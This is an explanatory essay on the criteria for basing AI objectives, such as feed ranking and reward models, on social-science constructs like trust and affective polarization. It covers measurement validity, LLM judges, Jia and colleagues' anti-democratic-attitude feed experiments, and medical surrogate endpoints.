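# Criteria for choosing a social-science construct as the basis of an AI objective

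## What it means to build an AI objective on a social-science construct

An AI objective is the quantity that developers train or configure a system to raise or lower. For algorithms that order social media posts, this has mostly been engagement, such as predicted clicks, replies and viewing time, while for chatbots it has largely been the approval of people who rate answers. Some researchers in computer science and the social sciences now propose that the objective instead be a property social scientists already know how to measure, such as hostility between political parties, trust among strangers or well-being.

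Some properties suit this purpose much better than others. Explaining why requires some terms from measurement theory. Suppose a city has an online discussion site where residents argue about parking, sell bicycles and look for babysitters. The owners want users to trust one another more.

### What the owners can and cannot see

Trust is a construct, a property that people cannot observe directly and instead infer from things they can observe. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers infer from income, wealth, education and occupation. These observable signs are called indicators. On the discussion site, indicators of trust might include a user's answer to a survey question or the way a user words a reply to a stranger.

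A scale is a fixed set of questions or ratings that people combine into one score and treat as a measure of the construct. For example, the site might ask users to rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agree with four statements about other users' honesty, then average the answers.

Mistaking an indicator for the construct can do harm. Jacobs and Wallach discuss models that American health systems use to pick patients for extra care. The models were supposed to find the patients with the greatest needs, but they predicted which patients would have the greatest costs. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with comparable needs, partly because they had less access to care, and only 18% of the patients picked by one such model were Black. Developers routinely make substitutions like this, usually without saying so. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) treats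 every proxy as a measurement model, including those behind everyday platform terms such as "toxicity" and "community health". A feed that ranks by clicks already contains an unstated theory of what is good for users.

### From a value to a score

In the 2023 commentary *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, Bernstein, Christin and colleagues give a four-step recipe: find a construct that measures the value, turn it into an automated model, check the model against human ratings, and build it into the ranking algorithm. In practice, defining the value comes before these steps, and finding out whether people changed comes after them.

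"Trust between users" is a loosely defined value. It could mean believing what others write, expecting fair treatment in a sale, or being willing to leave a child with someone. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, call such a broad set of meanings a background concept, and they ask developers to narrow it to an explicit definition before building anything. Suppose the owners settle on the expectation that other users, including strangers, will deal honestly with you. This becomes the anchor construct, from which they will derive the objective. Wallach and colleagues keep this stage separate from the engineering for a practical reason. Users and community groups can dispute a definition more easily than a classifier.

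Ideally, the owners borrow an existing, tested scale, because developing one is slow. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) presents a measure of how far people feel that an AI agent shares their values. Its development followed the usual stages of defining the construct, writing and refining the questions, checking whether the answers reflected one underlying factor or several, and evaluating the resulting scores. For trust among strangers, the owners can borrow a much older question, which asks whether most people can be trusted or whether you need to be very careful in dealing with them.

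Survey answers give person-level scores, which describe someone's attitude. The site has to rank posts, so it needs content-level scores, which here would estimate how far a post is likely to raise or lower its readers' trust in other users. The team therefore writes a codebook, a set of written rules for scoring items. According to Wallach and colleagues, the rules should at least describe the concept, define each pattern raters should look for, give examples and counterexamples, and explain how the pattern looks in different contexts. The team might use a scale from 1 to 5, give a high score to a post that disagrees with someone while assuming their good faith, and warn raters that flattery alone does not count. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) similarly adapted a survey measure of anti-democratic attitudes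 to score posts.

Two trained people can score a few hundred posts using the codebook. For the rest, the team gives the codebook to an LLM judge, a large language model that developers prompt or train to score content by such rules. The same method applies outside feeds. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers eight items that both people and language models can use to rate how much a chatbot flatters its users and tells them what they want to hear.

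### Whether the scores are any good

Jacobs and Wallach borrow a pair of questions that cover most of this. Reliability asks "can it be repeated?": it is the degree to which repeated or independent measurements agree. Validity asks "is it right?": it is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as the construct, for a stated use. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, ties the two to different kinds of error. In symbols,

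score = true level + bias + noise.

Noise varies from one measurement to the next and reduces reliability, while bias pushes every measurement in the same direction and reduces validity. Averaging many ratings reduces noise but not bias, so a judge that scores politeness as trust will keep making that error across a million posts. Validity also comes in degrees and is specific to a particular use. Wallach and colleagues insist that developers re-examine it whenever they use an instrument in a new context.

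The team would probably compare the LLM judge with the human raters by computing a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means the scores fit a rising straight line exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Scores can correlate perfectly without being equal, as they would if the judge rated every post half a point higher than the humans did.

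### Putting the score to work

Feed ranking is the automatic ordering of the posts that a user could see. Platforms typically train several models, each of which predicts one thing about a post. Bernstein and colleagues list some of the predictions in the ranking code that Twitter published: that the user will reply, that the author will respond to the reply, that the user will share the post, that the user will ask to see less of the same. The platform then combines the predictions into one number per post, often by a weighted sum. A construct can enter as one more term:

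post score = P(reply) + w × T,

where P(reply) is the predicted chance of a reply, T is the trust score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and w is a weight that the owners choose. Take an insulting post with a 30% chance of a reply and a trust score of 0, and a generous one with a 20% chance and a trust score of 1. The generous post ranks higher as soon as w exceeds 0.1. The whole dispute about how much trust is worth, compared with lively threads, ends up in that one weight.

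To train a chatbot, developers can use a reward model, which they train to predict how good people would find an answer. That prediction serves as the reward during the chatbot's training, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers could similarly add codebook scores for a construct to the reward, or train the reward model on them. Most of the field evidence concerns social media feeds, however, so claims about chatbots rely heavily on analogy.

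The last step is to test the effect on people. The site would randomly assign users to the old feed or the new one, wait, and give everyone the trust survey. Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals' scores vary. This makes results comparable across surveys with different units. If trust scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and the new feed raises the average by 0.06 points, the effect is 0.05 standard deviations.

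Real effects can be even smaller. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people using Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 American election. When the results were pooled, the rankings lowered an index of affective polarization, the gap between warmth toward one's own party and warmth toward the other, by 0.027 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. An earlier ten-day experiment on X, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), shifted feelings toward the other party by about two degrees on a 100-degree thermometer.

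Stray and colleagues also asked about trust in people generally, which rose by 1.7 points out of 100. That should give the owners of the discussion site only modest comfort, because the designers of four of the rankings targeted polarization, those of the fifth targeted news knowledge, and trust was not among the three primary outcomes that the team reports changed.

### The argument for doing it this way

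Bernstein and colleagues argue for using social science as a source of AI objectives. Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), a shorter version for general readers, presents this approach as an addition to existing ways of shaping AI systems, such as training on human feedback. Their argument has three premises.

1. Social scientists have spent decades defining, testing and refining measures of these constructs.
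2. The precision of their scales and codebooks carries over when someone rewrites them as instructions for a model.
3. Optimizing the resulting score therefore serves the value.

The first two are close to what Bernstein and colleagues write. The last is more of a reconstruction. Their proposal depends on it, but they warn that a gap always remains between a value and its "operational surrogate", and that a system can exploit this gap.

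Each premise calls for different criteria. Whether decades of refinement have produced sound measures depends on validation and agreement among scholars. Whether precision survives the rewriting depends on how consistently human raters and LLM judges apply the codebook, and on validating the measure again, because they are scoring a text instead of a person. The argument depends most on the step from a better score to a better world. That step can fail because the construct has little effect on what people care about, because the system can barely change the construct, because the score stops being meaningful when the system is optimized to raise it, or because more of the construct is good only up to a point.

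None of the premises covers who chooses the value. Bernstein and colleagues raise this question but leave it open. It needs a separate criterion, acceptability to the people affected.

### Three jobs for a construct

So far the trust score has been a target, which the system tries to raise. It could also be a constraint, a minimum the system must meet while it optimizes another score. For example, the site might rank posts purely by predicted replies, provided that the top twenty average at least 3 on the trust codebook. Or the owners could leave trust out of the ranking formula and monitor it instead, checking the score every month and using it to decide whether to withdraw a change.

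One study of YouTube's sidebar includes all of these jobs. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had language models reorder the recommended videos. The target was how well the videos matched what a viewer had recently watched. A second version of the prompt added constraints, telling the models to broaden the range of topics and political views and to move conspiratorial or extreme videos down. The researchers also measured how far each ranking favoured the viewer's own political side, which neither prompt told the models to change. With the target alone, two of the three models moved problematic videos up for viewers who had already watched some. Adding the constraints substantially reduced that exposure with all three models. It also made the recommendations somewhat less relevant, though they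 were still more relevant than YouTube's own. The constraints were soft, since instructions in a prompt don't guarantee any limit. The team used recorded viewing histories, so the results don't show how viewers would have reacted.

A construct may suit one job and not another. Ghasemian and colleagues measured problematic content with a classifier that was right, according to human labels, about 62% of the videos it flagged. That may be accurate enough to compare rankings, but a system that optimized directly against the flag would demote many ordinary videos. A judge that scores everything half a point too high is harmless when the site only sorts by its scores, since the order stays the same, but it would let through feeds that should fail a minimum score of 3. A survey that reaches two thousand users a month cannot rank individual posts, but it may be the best monitor the site has. In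 an experiment by Stray and colleagues, polarization fell, but an index of users' experience on the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. They recommend monitoring for such side effects.

### The criteria

A construct makes a better basis for an objective to the extent that it meets these conditions:

- Evidence supports reading its score as the construct, for the use that the designers have in mind.
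- Changing the construct changes the target outcome, meaning the thing people ultimately care about and for which the construct stands in.
- The measured construct responds to changes in the system's behaviour by enough to stand out from the noise.
- Scholars agree closely enough on what the construct is, and how to measure it, that the choice of definition does not settle the result in advance.
- Human raters and LLM judges who work from the codebook give the same item much the same score.
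- The people whose feeds or answers the system shapes can understand the construct and contest its use.
- The score keeps its meaning when a system, or the people responding to it, push hard to raise it.
- More of the construct is better over the whole range that the system can reach, or the designers know where it stops being better.

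## What a validated scale establishes, and what is lost when it is applied to content

The first criterion is evidence that a score can be interpreted as a measure of the construct for a particular use. People who build objectives on social science usually try to meet it by borrowing a "validated" scale. "Validated" can refer to several kinds of evidence, and a scale can have some of them without the others. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people answering questions about themselves, whereas a feed has to score posts.

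### The evidence behind the word

In the easiest cases, testers have something to check a score against. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, mention an employer who tests workers with blocks. The employer only wants the score to predict some criterion, such as how well people will do the job. If it does, the test has criterion validity. Cronbach and Meehl call this predictive when testers obtain the criterion after the test score and concurrent when they obtain both at about the same time.

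Content validity means that the questions cover the whole construct. Four statements about honest selling would cover only part of trust between users of the discussion site. Automated metrics can also leave out part of a construct. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) examines a metric for how well recommendations match a user's taste for popular or niche items. The metric gives the same score whether recommendations are too mainstream or too obscure, so it doesn't capture the direction of the error.

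No criterion can settle whether a test measures anxiety or trust, so testers have to build a case from many partial checks. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with an invented test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. Suppose the scores also correlate 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and 0.45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers find him. These correlations are examples of convergent validity, which is agreement with other measures of the same thing. If the scores also have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, ambition looks like a poor explanation. This is an example of discriminant validity, which means that the score does not track things it should be distinct from.

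Differences between groups can also be evidence that a scale is valid. Cronbach and Meehl cite a scale of attitudes toward the church on which churchgoers and non-churchgoers scored differently, as expected. If the two groups had not differed, the scale's validity would have been in doubt. A perfect split would also have been suspicious, because some people attend without enthusiasm.

Jacobs and Wallach applied these ideas to computational systems and argued that designers could have used them to anticipate some well-known harms. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, they divide construct validity into seven components. One, hypothesis validity, means that scores support what researchers already believe about the construct. If people who were cheated by someone on the discussion site score at least as high on the trust survey as everyone else, the owners should probably doubt the survey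 before they doubt that being cheated reduces trust.

Few scales have been through all of this. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that most researchers use the term "construct validity" without doing the quantitative work that Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown. A scale's popularity is therefore weak evidence that it is valid.

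### Cronbach's alpha and measurement invariance

The figure that papers often print beside a scale is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency. It rises when people who agree with one question also tend to agree with the others. If answers to each question vary by about the same amount,

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. Four trust questions with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 0.80. Eight such questions give 0.89, although none of them is any better than the first four.

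Cronbach's alpha measures reliability, but it is easy to mistake for a measure of validity. Four rewordings of a question about politeness would produce a very high alpha, even if the scale were labeled as a measure of something else. A good scale for a broad construct may have only a modest alpha, because questions about different parts of the construct should not all be nearly the same.

A scale has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the construct get the same score on average, whichever group they belong to. Suppose long-time residents picture their neighbours when they read "other users", while newcomers picture anonymous accounts. The residents could score higher even if both groups trust the site's users equally. Researchers usually check first whether the questions cluster in the same way in each group, then whether each question is tied equally closely to the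 construct across groups, and finally whether people at the same level give the same average answer. They can safely compare group averages only if the scale passes all three checks.

If the score used in an AI objective is not invariant across groups, it may run high for the way one group writes, and the algorithm will then demote that group's posts.

Samuel Messick, a psychologist who worked on educational testing, argued that all these kinds of evidence, including the consequences of using a score, inform a single judgement about whether a particular interpretation and use of that score is justified. A new use therefore needs its own evidence. A question that describes a country's mood well in an anonymous survey may still be a poor basis for deciding which posts a million people see.

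### How Jia and colleagues turned a survey into a codebook

Jia and colleagues carried out the whole process for a political feed, from choosing a scale to testing people's attitudes. They wanted to reduce partisan animosity, which they define as negative thoughts, feelings and behaviours toward the opposing party, but they chose a broader measure of anti-democratic attitudes, with eight variables, as their anchor construct. Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues had used those variables to test 25 interventions on 32,059 American partisans in *Megastudy Identifying Successful Interventions to Strengthen Americans’ Democratic Attitudes* (2022). Jia and colleagues cite this large-scale vetting as their main reason for choosing the measure. They also liked its breadth, since a real platform has to balance several values. They don't claim that it is perfect or the only construct that matters.

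Although the eight variables were vetted, there is reason to be wary of adding them into one score, as Jia and colleagues later did. Voelkel and colleagues treated them as separate outcomes and classed only three as anti-democratic attitudes: support for undemocratic practices, for partisan violence and for undemocratic candidates. They also found little overlap between the interventions that reduced animosity and those that reduced support for undemocratic practices or violence, although some of the other variables did move along with animosity.

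Two members of the team wrote a codebook and rated 405 political Facebook posts. They scored each post on eight variables, giving 1 if the variable was absent, 2 if it was somewhat present and 3 if it was strongly present, so totals could range from 8 to 24. The table paraphrases example questions from the survey and lists the factors that raters looked for in posts.

| Variable | What the survey asks people | What raters look for in a post |
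|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | How warmly they feel toward the other party, and how many cents they would give to one of its supporters | Partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Whether their party should reject the results of elections it loses | Support for undemocratic practices; partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
| Support for partisan violence | Whether violence by their party would be justified if the other party won more races | Support for partisan violence; partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
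| Support for undemocratic candidates | How they would vote if their party's candidate wanted to reject election losses | Support for undemocratic candidates; partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | How much they want representatives of both parties to work together | Name-calling or terms that reduce trust; emotion or exaggeration |
| Social distrust | Whether most people can be trusted | Name-calling or terms that reduce trust; emotion or exaggeration |
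| Social distance | How comfortable they are having close friends in the other party | Terms that increase distrust, hate or prejudice; emotion or exaggeration; events that damage communities |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Whether the other party's president won office lawfully | A partial account of the facts or a political stance on a controversial issue; emotion or exaggeration |

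"Emotion or exaggeration" appears in every row of the last column, but it was not in the original measure; the raters added it while developing the codebook. Its effect is clearest in the instructions for partisan violence, which the team later gave to GPT-4 as a prompt. A post gets 1 if it contains no support for violence, no name-calling and no emotion, 2 if it contains name-calling or emotion but no support for violence, and 3 if it contains all three. An angry post that never mentions violence therefore scores higher on support for violence than a calm, polite one. The rules don't cover a post that calmly endorses violence.

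Emotion alone is enough for a 2 on six of the eight variables, so the rules, read literally, give at least 14 points to a post that only expresses anger about potholes. The raters must have used some common sense, because about 79% of their ratings in the test set were 1s. Even so, the instructions contain much that the survey does not. The prompts for opposition to bipartisanship and social distrust list identical factors and differ only in the variable's name and definition.

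### Three studies of the resulting feed

Study 1 tested feeds that used the human ratings. In March 2023, the team randomly assigned 1,380 American partisans to one of seven conditions. Six groups read 60 political posts on a mock platform, which took about seven minutes on average, and the seventh saw no feed. Everyone then rated the parties on a 101-point thermometer. The researchers reversed the scores for the other party so that higher scores meant more animosity. The table compares each condition with the feed that ranked posts by engagement.

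| Condition | Difference in animosity (points) | Effect size (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| No feed | −8.07 | −0.40 |
| High-scoring posts moved down | −4.97 | −0.25 |
| Newest posts first | −4.82 | −0.23 |
| High-scoring posts replaced | −4.48 | −0.20 |
| High-scoring posts hidden behind a warning | −3.21 | −0.18 |
| Balance of liberal and conservative sources | −0.95 | −0.06 |

Downranking posts with high scores led to less animosity than engagement ranking did, without a measurable loss of viewing time or satisfaction. However, a feed that ignored the scores and showed the newest posts first did about as well (a difference of 0.17 points, p = .94). As Jia and colleagues acknowledge, this suggests that engagement ranking may be the main problem. The experiment therefore offers little evidence that the construct itself contributed to the reduction in animosity.

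The statistics also need some caution. There were 21 comparisons, and the paper states that the team corrected for them. But the p-value it reports for downranking, .02, is roughly what the reported difference and standard error give without correction.

Support for undemocratic practices, measured with four questions (Cronbach's alpha of 0.76), did not differ significantly between the feeds. Jia and colleagues point out that this attitude is known to resist short interventions, and this one lasted only seven minutes. Another possible explanation is that support for undemocratic practices contributed almost nothing to the posts' scores. In the test set, human raters gave 99% of posts the lowest rating for that variable, and the same was true of support for undemocratic candidates. Differences in the total score therefore came almost entirely from the other six variables, so the feed built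 on "anti-democratic attitudes" in practice ranked posts largely by hostility, slant and emotional tone.

The effects seemed to occur mainly among weak partisans. Replacing high-scoring posts reduced their animosity by 0.42 standard deviations, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.14 for strong partisans. The gap was much smaller for downranking, which reduced animosity by 0.29 among weak partisans and 0.22 among strong partisans. The team did not plan this analysis in advance, so the pattern is tentative and needs further testing.

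Study 2 replaced the human raters with GPT-4. The team refined its prompts on 205 posts and tested them on the other 200. The two human raters had agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.895 for the total score. Unlike Cronbach's alpha, this statistic measures agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. GPT-4's totals agreed with the human totals at an alpha of 0.78, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.75. Agreement was high for partisan animosity (0.81) and partisan violence (0.73). It was close to chance for support for undemocratic practices, but that category was so rare that agreement statistics are hard to interpret.

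Study 3, in June 2023, repeated the main comparison with 558 new participants. Compared with engagement ranking, animosity was 5.5 points lower (0.25 standard deviations) when downranking used GPT-4's ratings and 5.9 points lower (0.27 standard deviations) when it used human ratings. The replication makes the first result more credible and shows that an LLM judge could replace the human raters here. But Study 3 had no chronological feed, so it doesn't show whether downranking by these ratings reduces animosity more than ordering posts by time.

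### Which evidence survives the translation

Jia and colleagues asked American partisans how they felt about the other party, much as political scientists had done before them. The survey's existing evidence still applies to that use, and the thermometer was a reasonable way to measure the outcome. The difficulty is with the scores for posts.

Posts don't have attitudes, so the team rated how far each post "would promote" an attitude in its audience. These ratings are predictions about cause and effect, which the original scale doesn't test. A high Cronbach's alpha shows that people's answers are consistent with one another, but it doesn't show whether ratings of posts are. Correlations between a person's thermometer rating and other measures of that person don't transfer to posts either. The post ratings keep the eight variable names and some claim to content validity, but only to the extent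 that the factors in the codebook represent each variable.

The codebook also gives each post a single score, regardless of who reads it. If a Republican politician insults Democrats in a post, some Republicans may come to like Democrats less, Democrats who see it may come to like Republicans less, and others may just be embarrassed. To check such scores properly, researchers would have to show people individual posts and measure how their attitudes changed. Jia and colleagues tested whole feeds instead, which can show that a ranking worked but not that the score for any given post was right.

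Adding emotion to the codebook raises a problem of discriminant validity. A feed might reduce animosity because it shows less partisan hostility, or because it is calmer in general. Jia and colleagues note that anger can be an appropriate response to injustice and that protest is part of politics. If one group has more to protest about, or a more emphatic style, it may get higher scores for the same political attitude, which would be a failure of invariance. Jia and colleagues found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in how the feeds affected animosity, but that result compares readers and doesn't show that the codebook works the same way for both parties' posts.

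Using GPT-4 to rate the posts added another step. In Study 2, the model mostly reproduced the human totals, and it would have reproduced any bias in them as well. Jia and colleagues also warn that a model that interprets one community's language poorly might rate that community's posts incorrectly.

### When a text score measures something else

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, describe this problem more generally. They mainly discuss embeddings, the lists of numbers by which language models represent texts. Researchers often compute the distance between two embeddings and call it "novelty" or "creativity". In Li and colleagues' account, a text is the joint product of the construct, C, and nuisance attributes, Z, such as topic, style, length and author. The number that researchers extract may really be

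score = a × C + b × Z,

and they have no way of knowing a and b from the texts alone.

The argument uses a result about models that learn without labels. Such a model might place every text in a space with one axis for C and others for Z, where values on all the axes follow the same bell curve. Rotating the axes and adjusting the model to compensate would not change the texts it generates or their probabilities. Training that rewards only a good fit to the texts therefore does not favor an axis for hostility over one that mixes hostility with, say, immigration as a topic.

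An LLM judge's codebook defines C, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly, but the confusion can still arise. Li and colleagues argue that agreement with human raters isn't enough to rule it out. Their example is a toxicity classifier that matches human labels partly because both the humans and the classifier treat African American English as toxic, so the high correlation hides a shared error. They also doubt that larger models will solve the problem, since a better representation of a text still preserves its topic and style.

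Their remedy is the Construct Validity Protocol. Researchers first define the construct, list the nuisance attributes, and collect texts that experts consider high, low or borderline. They then design the instrument to reduce confusion, for instance by masking names. One suggestion is to have a language model rewrite each text with the construct removed and the topic kept, and to subtract the score of the rewritten version from that of the original. Finally, the researchers report up to five sets of checks:

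- The score stays stable when they make small changes, such as rewording a prompt.
- It agrees with an independent measure of the construct.
- Topic, style and length don't explain most of it, and it predicts human labels better than those attributes do alone.
- It separates the texts that experts placed at the high and low ends.
- It predicts later outcomes that it should predict, and fails to predict ones that it shouldn't.

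Li and colleagues tried the first and third checks on gratitude, using a dataset of comments that people had labelled for emotions. The score was fairly stable across eight versions of the method (0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). But nuisance attributes explained 78% of the score's variation, and topic accounted for nearly all of that. Adding the score to those attributes only slightly improved the prediction of human labels, raising the chance of ranking a grateful comment above a non-grateful one from 96.6% to 98.3%.

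This result also shows a weakness in the protocol. The team derived its topic measure from the words in each comment, and "thanks" is both a common word and the ordinary way to express gratitude. A large overlap with topic could therefore mean that topic contaminates the gratitude score, or that people express gratitude in predictable words. Researchers still need a theory of the construct to decide what counts as a nuisance. For Jia and colleagues' codebook, they would have to decide whether emotion is part of anti-democratic attitudes or merely tends to accompany them.

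In an audit of 17 influential papers that propose text measures of social constructs, Li and colleagues found that 11 properly tested reliability. Only one showed convergent validity to their standard, and none fully showed discriminant validity. They acknowledge that their coding covers only what the papers report, that it would benefit from independent second raters, and that nobody has yet run the full protocol on a new dataset. The pattern is still plausible, because agreement between raters takes far less work to measure than the other properties they checked.

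### What the owners of the discussion site would need

If the owners borrow the question about whether most people can be trusted, its long history in surveys will help them measure their users' trust before and after a change. They need new evidence for their codebook, and some of it is easy to gather. Trust researchers can check that the codebook covers the definition and includes nothing outside it. Someone should also test that every combination of factors leads to a score, a test that would have caught the gap in the partisan-violence prompt.

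The owners can then check whether the scores reflect things they should not measure. They might see how well topic, length and emotional tone predict the trust score, or rewrite posts in another dialect or from the opposing side of the parking dispute and check that the scores do not change. Jia and colleagues' results suggest also comparing the trust feed with one that shows the newest posts first and one that only demotes emotional posts. If the trust feed does no better than either, the owners have little reason to credit the construct for any improvement.

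Readers have to supply the rest of the evidence. The team could show randomly chosen users individual posts on the same topic with high or low scores, then ask how much they trust other people on the site. It should look at newcomers and long-time residents separately, and repeat at least part of the work after changing the model or moving to a different platform. This costs more than comparing an LLM judge with two trained raters, but it is the most direct test of what the codebook is meant to predict, which is how a post affects its readers.

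## Whether changing the construct changes the outcomes people care about

Suppose the owners of the discussion site collect all of that evidence and find that their score captures how a post affects readers' trust. The score could still be a poor objective, because the owners want trust mainly for the other things they expect it to bring, such as bicycle sales without fraud and parents who can find a babysitter. A feed that raised trust without improving any of these target outcomes would have achieved little.

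### Predicting an outcome and changing it

Even if people who score higher on a construct tend to have better outcomes, raising someone's score may not improve that person's outcomes. Cronbach and Meehl's employer, who tests workers with blocks, only needs the scores to predict how well they will work. An employer who gave the whole staff block lessons to make them better workers would need higher scores to cause better work, and the lessons probably wouldn't help. An AI objective also needs the causal claim, because the system tries to change people's trust rather than select people who are already trusting.

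Long-time residents might average 5 on the site's trust scale and complete ten sales or favours a year, while newcomers average 3 and complete four. Between the two groups, each extra point of trust goes with three extra exchanges a year. But residents may complete more exchanges because they know more people, and trust may make no difference within either group. In that case, a feed that raised newcomers' average trust from 3 to 5 would add no exchanges. The trust survey would have predictive validity, because it forecasts who will trade, but it would lack causal validity, meaning evidence that changing the construct changes the outcome.

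The obvious remedy is an experiment that changes trust and counts exchanges. Unfortunately, almost anything that changes trust also changes something else.

### Surrogates in medicine

A surrogate is a measure used in place of a target outcome that is slow, rare or expensive to observe. Medicine has relied on surrogates for decades, and this has sometimes harmed patients. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and they often prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. The researchers first confirmed that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned 1,498 of these patients to receive either a drug (encainide or flecainide) or a placebo. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*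 (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The usual explanation is that the drugs, which slow electrical signals in the heart, could themselves trigger a fatal rhythm.

Ross Prentice, a biostatistician, had proposed a strict standard for surrogates in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the target outcome. Statisticians usually break this down into four conditions:

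1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the target outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the target outcome.
4. Among people with the same value of the surrogate, those who had the treatment and those who did not have the same chances of each outcome.

In symbols, the last condition is

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

It rules out any route from the treatment to the outcome that bypasses the surrogate. The CAST drugs had such a route, and a feed could easily have one too. For example, a feed might raise readers' trust in one another by demoting posts that warn about scams, which would also lead them to lose more money.

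This condition is hard to check because it requires data on the target outcome, which researchers use a surrogate to avoid collecting. The comparison can also mislead, since a user whose trust reached 5 because of the new feed may differ in many ways from one who reached 5 without it. And a surrogate that meets the condition for one treatment may fail it for the next, so a good result with one version of a ranking algorithm might not hold after a redesign.

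### When the surrogate improves and the outcome gets worse

Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases in which a treatment improves a surrogate, and improving the surrogate is good for the outcome, but the treatment still makes the outcome worse. This can happen because the treatment also harms the outcome in another way, or because of differences between people. For example, the treatment could be a feed that changes how warmly people feel toward the other party, with warmth as the surrogate and a score for willingness to accept an election defeat as the outcome.

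| Group | Share of users | Change in warmth | Effect of each point of warmth on the outcome | Change in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth doesn't affect the outcome | 80% | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Warmth affects the outcome | 20% | −5 | +0.2 | −1 |
| Average | | +3 | +0.04 | −0.2 |

Average warmth rises by 3 points (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5), yet the average outcome falls by 0.2 (0.2 × −1). No one in this example is worse off for feeling warmer. A team that knew only the averages would multiply 3 by 0.04 and predict an improvement of 0.12, because it would be missing the last term of this equation:

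average change in outcome = average change in warmth × average effect per point + covariance.

The covariance measures whether warmth rises most in the people for whom it matters most. Here it is −0.32, enough to reverse the sign.

In real feeds, an intervention may well change the construct mostly in people who contribute little to the outcome. In Jia and colleagues' first study, for example, replacing hostile posts seemed to work mainly on weak partisans. If the risk to elections comes mostly from strong partisans, the average reduction overstates the benefit. Designers should therefore check whether the construct changed in the people whose behaviour worries them.

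### Affective polarization as a stand-in for democratic health

Several experiments with social media feeds have reduced affective polarization. Many people care about this result because they expect partisans who hate the other side to tolerate cheating or violence to beat it. If that expectation is right, warmth toward the other party is a useful surrogate for the health of a democracy.

In the United States, it is doubtful even that affective polarization predicts anti-democratic attitudes. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* divided survey respondents into thirds by affective polarization. The most polarized third was the most likely to support partisan censorship and to put party loyalty above the Constitution in a contested election. But the least polarized third was the most supportive of political violence and of reducing the number of polling stations in areas that favour the other party.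 All these differences were small.

Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023) tested the causal claim in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, using five experiments with 12,341 participants in total. Four of the experiments used a trust game. One player receives some money and can send part of it to a second player; the amount sent is tripled, and the second player decides how much to send back. Every participant was the second player and believed that their partner belonged to the other party. In all three rounds, the partner either sent a large share or sent nothing, and the researchers led participants to believe that their own party was the main reason. To check that the results didn't depend on this game, the researchers used a different method in the fifth experiment. They corrected people's mistaken beliefs about the other party and asked them to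 think about a friend who supported it.

The generous partner greatly improved people's feelings toward the other party. Broockman and colleagues estimate that the experiments reversed the equivalent of three decades of change in affective polarization. People also became more comfortable with the idea of socializing with the other side. The researchers found no effect on support for democratic norms, support for bipartisanship, or people's estimates of unemployment and COVID-19 deaths.

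Two of the experiments also tested whether animosity makes voters overlook their own side's failings. Participants gave their views on several issues, and some then saw how their member of Congress had voted on three of them. If it does, people with warmer feelings toward the other party should have reacted more strongly to votes they disliked, but they did not. Broockman and colleagues argue that people making a concrete political choice have more relevant things to consider, such as the economy or a candidate's positions. Abstract survey questions leave those considerations out, so they may exaggerate the importance of animosity. Validating a construct with a general question about democracy could therefore be misleading.

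In *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes*, Voelkel, Chu and colleagues (2022) tested three other interventions in three studies with 8,385 participants. Some participants wrote about a supporter of the other party whom they liked and respected. Others learned what the other party's supporters really thought about a policy. Others watched a video about the friendship between Joe Biden and John McCain, while the control group watched one about the history of neckties. Dislike of the other party fell by about 2 to 4 points on a 101-point scale, and people generally treated its supporters better in games with real money. The team found no significant reduction in support for undemocratic candidates, support for partisan violence, or willingness to put party goals ahead of democratic procedure.

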